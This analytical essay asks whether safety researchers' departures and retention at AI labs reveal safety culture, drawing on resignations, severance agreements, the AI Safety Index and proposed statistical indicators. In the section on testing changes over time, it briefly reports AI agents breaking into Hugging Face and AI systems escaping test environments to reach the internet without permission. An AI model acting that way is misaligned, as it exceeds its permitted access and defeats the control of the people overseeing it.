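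If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are no sign of a poor safety culture, because a lab that handles dangerous technology has to control who sees what. If the researchers are right, the dismissals reflect worse on OpenAI than any resignation, because the company would have punished people for the kind of openness a good safety culture depends on. The answer depends on what the researchers shared, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the type of information was crucial to judging whether the company's response was reasonable, 爱范儿 reported.

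The dismissals could also affect later retention data. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their removal had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, some colleagues might leave and others might stay and say less. Only the departures would raise attrition, although the damage to safety culture would be much the same in both cases.

### Giving up shares to leave or to speak

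Anyone can say that they resigned out of conscience, but the claim is more credible if they gave up something valuable to do so. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because people who do not mean what they say are unlikely to make it. The clearest example at AI labs is giving up shares.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Investors at the time expected the company to go public within weeks. Nobody has published the size of his grant, but if it was $4 million over four years, with an eighth vesting after six months, he gave up $500,000 by not waiting two more months. Leaving at once must then have been worth at least that much to him, whatever his reasons.

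Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. For Anthropic, this answers the suspicion some people have that AI researchers' warnings are a way of advertising how powerful their products are. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well, so the shares make his statement more credible, if they affect it at all.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what he says, but he may still be wrong. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because he believed that pressure to race forces a company to cut corners. His sacrifice is good evidence of how seriously he took the race between labs, but almost no evidence of how Anthropic was treating risk in the summer of 2026.

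Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI anyway when it asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose vested shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone who gives up shares by resigning may want rest, a new city or a better manager. Kokotajlo stood to gain only the freedom to speak, so his motive is much easier to identify. He kept the shares in the end, but he did not know he would when he refused.

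After Robinson's essay, one online critic proposed that everyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out, according to 爱范儿. Disclosure would be useful, especially if it also covered unvested shares. Forfeiting $5 million in unvested shares is a strong signal even from a researcher who has already sold $10 million of stock, but leaving the day after the last shares vest is not. Someone who gives up little money by resigning can still describe accurately what happened, so Robinson's pay does not settle whether his description of OpenAI's launches is true.

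### Agreements that keep leavers quiet

For years, the agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign limited what outsiders could learn about OpenAI. From at least 2019, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which were often most of what they had earned there. Even acknowledging the agreement's existence could breach it, so former employees who signed could not explain why they were silent.

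Kokotajlo shared the details with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in May 2024, just after Leike resigned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company told former staff that it would not enforce the promises or cancel their shares. Even without enforcement, the threat had given people a strong reason to keep quiet.

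Public complaints about OpenAI from before and after May 2024 are therefore not comparable. Suppose ten people a year leave over safety. If one in ten speaks publicly under the old agreement and half do after it changes, complaints rise from one a year to five even though the company treats risk the same way. We should also not read much into friendly farewells from before the change. Six months after voting to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it or been polite, and outsiders cannot know whether an agreement played any part.

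Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that they had been standard in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested shares, had begun removing them the month before, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The financial pressure was much weaker than at OpenAI, but the clauses could still have kept some early leavers quiet. The lack of public criticism from people who left Anthropic before mid-2024 is therefore weaker evidence that they were content than it seems.

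Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce such a clause. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir about the company because of a severance agreement she signed in 2017. Her book was not about the safety of AI models, but Meta researchers with similar agreements have good reason to expect the company to enforce them, which may partly explain why so few Meta researchers appear in lists of public resignations.

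Former staff may also keep quiet when no contract requires it. They may have friends at the lab, need its cooperation in their next job or be unable to explain their concerns without revealing confidential work. Those who think the lab can still improve may also worry that public criticism will put off safety-minded applicants who would help improve it. The people who speak out may therefore be those who have given up on the lab, and their accounts may be gloomier than what colleagues who left with similar worries but kept quiet would say.

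### Which departures become public

Public explanations can make safety seem a more common reason for leaving than it is, whereas silence has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 people leave a lab, ten of them over safety. Five of those ten explain their departure publicly, but only two of the other 90 do, since few people publicly explain a move for higher pay. Five of the seven public explanations, or 71%, would then be about safety, compared with 10% of all departures. Counting public safety complaints would miss half of the safety departures, while using their share of all public explanations would overstate how common those departures were by a factor of about seven.

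Public statements also cluster even when departures don't. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Benton had left Anthropic about a week and a half before the post appeared and had planned to write about his decision "at some point", but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. Adler left in late 2024 but didn't announce it until January 2025. An analyst looking for waves of resignations should therefore use the dates people left rather than the dates of their essays.

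Separate events are easy to conflate, as early October 2026 shows. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the three dismissals on 2 October, and Robinson's essay appeared within about a day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as joining "a growing chorus" of employees raising alarms. More people were certainly speaking out, but no lab has published figures that would show whether more safety staff were leaving.

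The number of headlines about departures also partly reflects what journalists expect of each lab. Axios found Coxon's resignation especially striking because Anthropic had a reputation for caution. The same resignation from a company without that reputation might have received almost no attention. Sharma's letter made international news although it contained no specific complaint. Anthropic's public departures may therefore be over-reported compared with Meta's, while OpenAI is so well known that almost anyone who leaves its safety teams gets coverage.

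Even a complete list of departures would omit people who share a leaver's fears but stay in their jobs. Two of Coxon's senior colleagues, for example, stayed after publicly supporting parts of his warning.

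## Why worried staff stay, and protest from inside

People who stay at an AI lab, or even join one, may believe it is endangering the world. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) safely, and that a wiser world would not yet let any of them try.

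He went anyway because he thought it might be where he could help most. He also believed Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he did not treat this as decisive, since a safety researcher can do useful work inside a harmful company. Someone who reasons like this could stay at a lab while its conduct got steadily worse.

Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. His decision to join is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic compares with those competitors on safety. It is not evidence that Anthropic is safe, and he published his reasons partly to stop people from reading it that way.

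### Arguments for staying

Even at a careless lab, a few worried people may be able to reduce the danger. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines ten of them at a company that pays lip service to AI risk. They would have little influence and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. The company would keep a safety measure they introduced only if it was cheap and created almost no work for anyone else. Shlegeris still concludes that ten such people are "much better than zero", and he usually advises safety researchers against leaving a company that has very few of them.

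Some readers of the post doubted that the ten could do much. One replied that almost every useful safety measure makes someone's job harder, and guessed that the group would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. Another thought the company might cut them off from other teams or stop hiring people like them. If these critics are right, the ten would be wasting their time, but they would stay, and count as retained employees, as long as they believed they were helping.

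Shlegeris made an exception for Anthropic, where one more person would add much less because many others would already try to put safety measures in place. His advice gives safety researchers the strongest reason to stay where they have the fewest allies. If they followed it, a careless lab might keep all ten of its safety researchers while a careful lab with 200 lost some each year to places that needed them more. Ranking the labs by attrition among safety staff would then wrongly put the careless lab ahead.

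A researcher may also stay because she thinks her replacement would care less. If she resigns, the lab might hire someone who is happy to approve a test result she would have questioned. Like Hirschman's railway, the lab would lose one of its strongest critics. This argument is also more persuasive at a careless lab, which probably attracts fewer applicants who share her concerns. At a lab that recruits heavily from the AI safety community, her replacement would probably have similar worries.

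At Anthropic, many staff seem to believe that a careful lab must not fall behind careless ones. According to Nolan, Coxon said that colleagues who understood the danger kept building because they thought no rival would act as responsibly, and that Anthropic therefore had the best chance of making very powerful AI safe. This reasoning only requires a lab to be more careful than its competitors. If every lab halved its safety testing, staff at the most careful one would have as much reason to stay as before. Its retention might still reflect how staff rank the labs, but it would not show that all of them had become more dangerous.

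Staff at several labs can believe this about their own employer at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described emails that had surfaced in court cases to Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In those emails, he said, OpenAI's founders claimed to have started the company to prevent a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over safety. An April Fools' Day post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, mocks this pattern by proposing that worried staff leave Anthropic and found a safer lab, with a non-profit board that could fire the chief executive, much like OpenAI's.

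### The case for leaving Anthropic

Carlsmith listed several serious objections to his own decision to join Anthropic. Frontier AI companies speed up the race, and Anthropic may too. People who want to slow AI down could perhaps push harder from outside. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise it. Each new hire also lends the company credibility it may not deserve.

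He replied that he felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about one with it, and that labs are well placed to do some things that would slow development, such as publishing credible evidence of danger. He had no real answer to the concern that safety researchers are concentrated at one company, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, came to a harsher view after quitting in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the output of Anthropic's. He thought its distrust of competitors and of China had made cooperation harder between labs and between countries.

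Someone persuaded by these arguments might leave Anthropic even if its safety tests were excellent, because they object to its part in the race. Their departure would be as poor an indicator of the company's safety culture as Carlsmith's arrival was.

The arguments for staying distort retention data more when more staff accept them. Suppose a careful lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 8 leave in a typical year. The lab then becomes careless. Staff who believe they should stay and help still leave at 8% a year, but the rest now leave at 30%. If 60 of the 100 believe they should stay, about 17 people leave in the next year, which an analyst would probably notice. If 90 believe it, about 10 leave, and an increase from 8 to 10 could easily be due to chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a survey of how common such beliefs are at any lab.

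Shlegeris's conversations with people who left AI companies over a lack of caution suggest that working conditions matter too. He wrote that most of them left because they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and that most did not directly criticise their old employer afterwards. One commenter disagreed, counting about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. If Shlegeris is right about why most of them left, a careless lab could keep its safety researchers by treating them well and not interfering with their work.

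### Dissent inside the labs in 2026

Some worried staff have stayed and spoken out publicly. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor, in its dispute with the US Department of War. Reece (2026) quotes their warning that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI development. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone.

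The letter is good evidence that many people who stay at AI labs are worried, but poor evidence that they disagree with their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that her boss has signed, especially one that calls for government action without asking any company to stop.

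After Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both appear to have kept their jobs.

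However, Hubinger and Marks mostly supported what Coxon said about the technology and the race. Anthropic's leaders have publicly warned about the same dangers, so agreeing with Coxon on this did not contradict the company. Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan came closer to criticism. Either man would have tested Anthropic's tolerance more by naming a release he thought the company should have stopped.

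OpenAI staff seem to have changed what the company did. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. The company attributed its positions to its technology's rapid progress. Curi also reports that executives at AI companies were responding to political pressure and safety incidents, so the researchers may have been only part of the reason.

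An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, retention and safety are linked, because the threat of researchers leaving makes the lab more careful, which gives them less reason to leave. But retention would be just as high at a lab where the researchers were content and had never asked for anything.

### Is tolerated dissent better evidence than low attrition?

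Staff who can criticise their employer in public without losing their jobs can probably also tell a manager that a test went badly. This openness is much closer to what safety culture means than a low attrition rate is. Boeing's staff survey revealed a fear of reporting undue pressure, which attrition figures would not have shown.

Dissent could be a fairly unreliable sign of safety culture and still be more useful than attrition. On the earlier estimate from the nurses, the organisation with lower attrition has the better safety culture 55% of the time. Suppose staff at one lab dissent openly without punishment and staff at another do not. This difference would be stronger evidence than attrition if, in such comparisons, the lab with open dissent had the better culture more than 55% of the time.

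But a lab may tolerate critics because it needs them. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and enormous leverage over their employers. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams. How a lab treats a critic it could replace within a month, such as a junior tester, would be better evidence of whether staff can speak freely.

What people are free to criticise also matters, and staff may have had more influence over OpenAI's politics than over its launches. Researchers there openly opposed a political donation and got their way. But Robinson resigned at about the same time, criticising the company's approach to launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems after release "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

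OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, suggests that the freedom to dissent can change quickly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter. An analyst who judged OpenAI by its open dissent in September 2026 would probably have rated it highly. If the three are right that their dismissal left colleagues afraid to speak, the analyst would have had to lower that rating within days, long before any resignations appeared in career records.

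Open dissent may not indicate a healthy safety culture. Managers might listen politely and change nothing, or move critics away from important projects without firing them. Staff might criticise only rivals, governments and the industry in general. The absence of public protest is even harder to interpret, because staff may keep quiet out of fear or because managers already act on their private complaints.

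### How belonging affects judgement

Even staff who know how their lab handles safety may misjudge it. Zarkesh came to doubt his own judgement of Anthropic, writing that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach conclusions we want to be true.

Zarkesh argues that Anthropic justifies building powerful models largely by its distrust of other developers, so the better its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend their own work. He adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it especially painful to consider that they may have done harm, and that colleagues with the same bias are unlikely to point it out. He also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its decision to bring in outside evaluators, its delay of a major training run and its transfer of many researchers to safety work.

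Zarkesh pointed out that few people leave Anthropic, so few have had the change of perspective he had. High retention can therefore reduce the number of informed critics. An outsider who takes both low attrition and a lack of critical former staff as signs of a good culture may be counting the same fact twice.

His new surroundings may have influenced him too. He spent much of the three months after leaving talking to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and anyone who gives up a job has a reason to believe that leaving was right. The change in his views suggests that where he worked affected his judgement, but it does not prove that his later view is correct.

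*What just happened?*, an essay about AI alignment research, makes a similar criticism of AI companies in general. It argues that the future could go in so many ways that researchers who want to believe their work is useful can easily convince themselves by concentrating on the futures in which it is.

Kokotajlo told Douthat that he left OpenAI partly because he did not think the company was on track to make the right decisions about controlling superintelligence. He reached that view while still an employee, so working at a lab does not always prevent people from judging it harshly. But he also said it was hard to tell what the leaders of AI companies really thought, because their words should not be taken at face value. Even a perceptive employee may therefore not know how those leaders would behave in a crisis.

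Carlsmith anticipated some of these problems. He worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber and that owning its shares would influence him. He planned to stay in contact with people who disagreed and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. Because he had published many of his views before joining, readers can check whether they change.

Decisions to join can also rest on little knowledge of a lab's safety work. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, written from memory four years later, Vendrov (2026) recalls choosing between Anthropic and a short contract at OpenAI in about late 2022. He thinks he made up his mind during a chat with an Anthropic co-founder, who told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. An analyst could not have distinguished his choice from one based on a careful study of both labs.

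When employees share a source of beliefs, their judgements are also less independent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and talks twice a month. If the errors in any two employees' judgements have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion of n employees is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of people judging independently:

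n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the judgments of 5,000 employees had a correlation of just 0.05, an invented figure, they would be equivalent to about 20 independent judgments. Hiring another 5,000 people would barely change that number. The same would apply at OpenAI if most staff believed they could safely fix problems after a launch.

Insiders are probably more reliable about specific events than about whether their employer is good for the world. Robinson knows how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, and Zarkesh knows something about how Anthropic weighed safety against falling behind. Career records show only whether each person stayed. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he would raise its two-year retention rate even though he calls its culture broken. Zarkesh praises Anthropic's safety work, but he would lower its rate because he left after about 22 months.

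## Testing the figures against other evidence and building better ones

To test whether staff movement tracks safety culture, we need a separate measure of how labs treat risk. The most detailed public one is the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies about twice a year. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

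### How the AI Safety Index treats departures

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator, on reporting culture, covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect someone to act on them. It draws on whistleblowing cases, non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, what leaders say about dissent, outside evidence of psychological safety, leaks of safety information, and "departures linked to safety governance". The last category would include a researcher who resigned over a launch but not an engineer who left for higher pay.

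The institute gave the experts named cases, not departure rates. OpenAI's entry covers its safety resignations and the firing of an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. DeepMind's entry includes an engineer's claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. It also includes complaints unrelated to AI risk, made by a Google salesperson and a former Google Cloud director about their managers' personal conduct. A company as large as Google will produce more such cases than a small one, even if its staff are just as free to speak.

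The institute's benchmark for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine entries reports such a survey. The threshold may be too low. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. If the other 71% felt free to speak, Boeing would have met the threshold two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

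The leading labs score similarly on their written whistleblowing policies. On a ten-point scale, the institute gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. All nine companies scored zero for tracking whether their whistleblowing systems work, which would include counting cases of retaliation. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The Index is therefore a rough measure of culture, though it covers much that career records cannot.

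### Retention compared with the Index

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. Its scores run from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Index score, Winter 2025 | Two-year retention, SignalFire | Arrivals-to-departures ratio, Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
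| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | 1.10 | 64% | 3 (2025) |

By our calculation, the correlation between the Index scores and retention is 0.72. With only four companies, that is very little evidence that the two are related. If two measures are unrelated and both follow bell curves, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely in a sample of four, so a correlation of 0.72 or higher would occur by chance 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99.

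The result also depends heavily on Meta, whose retention rate covers the whole company during a period of large layoffs. Without Meta, the correlation falls to 0.27. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, we would need about 14 companies to have a good chance of detecting it, but the 2026 Index covers nine.

DeepMind ranks second of the four by retention and last by Zeki's ratio, partly because the retention rate follows people hired several years before the period the ratio covers. In spring 2023 DeepMind's ratio was about 12, which would have put it second by that measure too. The Index scores correlate almost as well with Zeki's ratios (0.67) as with retention, so an analyst could cite the Index in support of either measure, even though the two rank DeepMind so differently.

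The comparison is also partly circular, because the Index counts some departures. The direct overlap is small. Departures are one of six kinds of evidence for one of four indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about 0.7% of the score. The experts choose their own weights within each area, but departures are unlikely to dominate the score.

Reputation is probably a bigger problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. A lab that publishes a lot of safety research gives the experts more to reward and attracts researchers who want to publish. Its score and its hiring ratio could both be high because it is open about its work, regardless of what it does when a test result threatens a launch.

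*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides a second comparison, scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, against a median of 18%. But this does not independently confirm the Index's results, because the Index takes its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the study.

### How much high retention should change our minds

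Suppose we think a lab is equally likely to have a strong or a weak safety culture, and then learn that its retention is high. How far our view should move depends on how often each kind of lab has high retention. If the chance is 70% with a strong culture and 50% with a weak one, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Multiplying it by the odds we started with gives the new odds:

1 × 1.4 = 1.4 to 1, or 1.4 / 2.4 = 58%

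High retention raises the chance of a strong culture only from 50% to 58%. The 70% and 50% are assumptions, and they are slightly more generous than the evidence from nurses, which implied a figure of about 55%. Under the same assumptions, low retention would lower the chance of a strong culture to 38%, making it somewhat more informative than high retention.

Rising share prices weaken the evidence further. At a lab whose shares have tripled in value, most people may stay whether the safety culture is strong or weak. If the chance of high retention is 90% under a strong culture and 85% under a weak one, learning that retention is high raises the probability of a strong culture from 50% to only 51%.

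Several weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Raising our confidence from 50% to 90% would take seven independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. SignalFire's and Zeki's figures do not count as two of these if both firms rely on the same career profiles.

### Critics of Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

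The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the group a rare coalition. Some signatories work for other AI companies, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may have signed for different reasons.

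The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed too, four months after the institute's panel ranked Anthropic first. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted Tegmark calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the pursuit of self-improving AI. The institute cited Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

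These judgements are compatible. Anthropic got the panel's best overall grade, but that was a C+, and it got only a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI. The Index mostly compares what companies do and disclose, whereas the statement condemns what Anthropic is trying to build. A company can test its models carefully, listen to its staff and still pursue a dangerous goal, so high retention does not show that the goal is safe.

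The prospectus can also support a critical reading of Anthropic's priorities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought it wanted to sound like a normal company, as most companies do when they sell shares. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so this one is weak evidence of what managers say when a tester brings them a bad result.

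One charge in the statement is that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court employees as well as investors. If so, its success in hiring from rivals partly reflects how applicants imagine the company, and they know less about it than people who have worked there for a year. If the branding were misleading, we would expect many safety-minded people to join and an unusual number of them to leave once they had seen how the company worked. An analyst could look for this pattern by tracking people who moved to Anthropic from other labs' safety teams, although unvested shares might keep disappointed recruits from leaving.

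### Testing for changes over time

Comparing a lab with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing four very different companies. If staff respond to how their lab treats risk, safety staff should leave at a higher rate after the lab weakens a commitment or has a serious incident.

There have been plenty of such events to study. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds. Anthropic did so in February 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems had recently escaped their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

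Nobody has published departure rates for the months before and after these events. SignalFire published its retention rates too early to allow that comparison, and Zeki's published figures show a trend only for DeepMind, whose ratio was already falling.

To test the effect of Anthropic's decision, an analyst could compare departures between March and August 2026 with those in the same months of 2025. She would do this separately for safety staff and other technical staff. Suppose the six-month leaving rate rose from 4% to 8% among safety staff and from 4% to 5% among the others. Safety staff would have had an extra rise of three percentage points:

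(8 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 3

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The second group is essential because both events happened close to a share sale, which could also have raised departures. News of Anthropic's planned tender offer came out in the same month as its policy change, and OpenAI's staff sold shares a month after the break-in.

The test could detect only a large effect. With 200 safety staff and 10% annual attrition, as in the earlier example of share sales, departures over six months would have to rise from about 10 to 16 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

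The number of moves between labs might not change if every lab lowers its standards together, since no rival becomes more attractive. This is a realistic possibility because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. The analyst should therefore also count moves to evaluators, universities and governments.

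The analyst should choose the events before looking at the departures. Companies revise their safety frameworks repeatedly, and according to the same study, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable revision from a weaker commitment when companies don't explain their changes. Anyone who chose the events afterwards could probably find a suspicious revision shortly before any month with many departures. Staff may also hear about a decision before the public does, so the analyst should examine the two months before each announcement separately.

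A clear rise in departures among safety staff would be good evidence that they react to their lab's decisions about risk. No rise would be harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, and many of its safety staff may agree with that. Others may have disliked the decision but stayed to argue against the next one.

The Index does not measure change reliably enough to compare with the departures. Anthropic's score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 between the winter and summer editions, even though the summer panel criticised the company's retreat from the pause pledge. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the retreat. But the institute had also added two indicators and changed some of the panel, so even a larger change in the score would have been hard to explain.

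### A better indicator

The most useful movement figure would compare safety staff with other technical staff at the same lab, because a rise in the company's share price or a round of layoffs is likely to affect both groups. If safety staff leave much faster than similar colleagues, something about their work or their view of the company is probably different.

The indicator would be the number of safety staff who left during a year, divided by the number who would have left if their departure rate had matched that of colleagues with similar tenure and unvested shares. A value of 1 would mean that safety staff left at the same rate as those colleagues, and a value of 2 that they left at twice that rate. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary lab.

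| Time at the lab | Unvested shares | Safety staff | Leaving rate of other technical staff | Safety staff expected to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year | Large | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Under a year | Small | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| A year or more | Large | 50 | 8% | 4 |
| A year or more | Small | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All safety staff | | 200 | | 18 |

If 27 safety staff left, the indicator would be 27 / 18 = 1.5. A simpler comparison could miss the difference. Suppose 12% of all other technical staff left, because more of them had been there for years and had few shares left to vest. The 27 departures are 13.5% of the safety staff, so the unadjusted ratio would be only 1.1.

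**Sample size.** Even with 200 safety staff, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.5 would run from about 1.0 to 2.2. If the normal attrition rate is 10% a year, an analyst would need to follow about 115 safety staff for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, and about 390 to have the same chance of detecting a rate 1.5 times the normal one. A lab with a 30-person safety team would need nearly four years of data to detect the doubling, and its culture might change in that time. These estimates assume that people decide to leave independently of one another. Clusters of departures would increase the uncertainty.

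A lab's personnel records contain most of the data the calculation needs: each person's team, start date, share grants, end date and whether they resigned. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version by tracking the researchers named on safety papers. The Future of Life Institute lists such papers from 2023 to May 2026, with 46 from Anthropic, 40 from DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. After removing outside collaborators, an analyst could check career profiles to see who had left.

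This method would miss people who test models before launch and rarely publish. It also wouldn't show anything about employees' shares, although the date someone joined gives a rough idea of what theirs are worth. A person hired just before a lab's value tripled probably has more to lose by leaving than someone hired just afterwards.

The analyst should also record where people went and why. The categories for reasons should separate complaints about one lab's handling of risk from complaints about the whole industry, and should also include pay, family, other reasons and "unknown". Two people should code each case independently to show how often they disagree.

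Researchers coding the reasons for departures should use what the leaver wrote, because news reports can suggest different codes for the same departure. Fortune's (2026) summary of Coxon's resignation suggests a complaint about Anthropic's priorities, while the remarks quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* put more of the blame on the race between labs. Coxon trained models, so he would belong in the comparison group under either code.

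A high value of the indicator would probably be stronger evidence about safety culture than a company's retention rate is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the indicator exceeds 2 at 10% of labs with a strong safety culture and 30% of labs with a weak one. If we initially thought a lab was equally likely to have either culture, a value above 2 would raise the chance of a weak one from 50% to 75%. A value near 1 would be much weaker evidence, because worried staff may stay to help.

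Even a high value could have a cause other than poor safety culture. If a government institute started hiring safety researchers, they would leave every lab faster while other engineers left at the usual rate. An analyst could spot this because the indicator would rise at all the labs at once. Safety researchers might also leave a careful lab because they thought a careless one needed them more, which would be harder to detect unless the analyst knew where they went and why.

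### How a lab could game it

Once investors or regulators paid attention to the indicator, labs would have a reason to improve it without improving their culture. The easiest way would be to change who counts as safety staff. A lab could start counting 100 contented spam-filter engineers as safety staff, or move an unhappy researcher to a product team before she resigned. To prevent this, an auditor could set the list of safety staff at the start of each year and track everyone on it, even if they changed teams.

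A lab could also pay safety staff special bonuses to stay. This is harder to condemn, since paying safety researchers well is sensible and keeps their knowledge in the company. But it would make the indicator less useful for judging what those staff think. Adjusting for bonuses as well as shares would help if the lab disclosed them.

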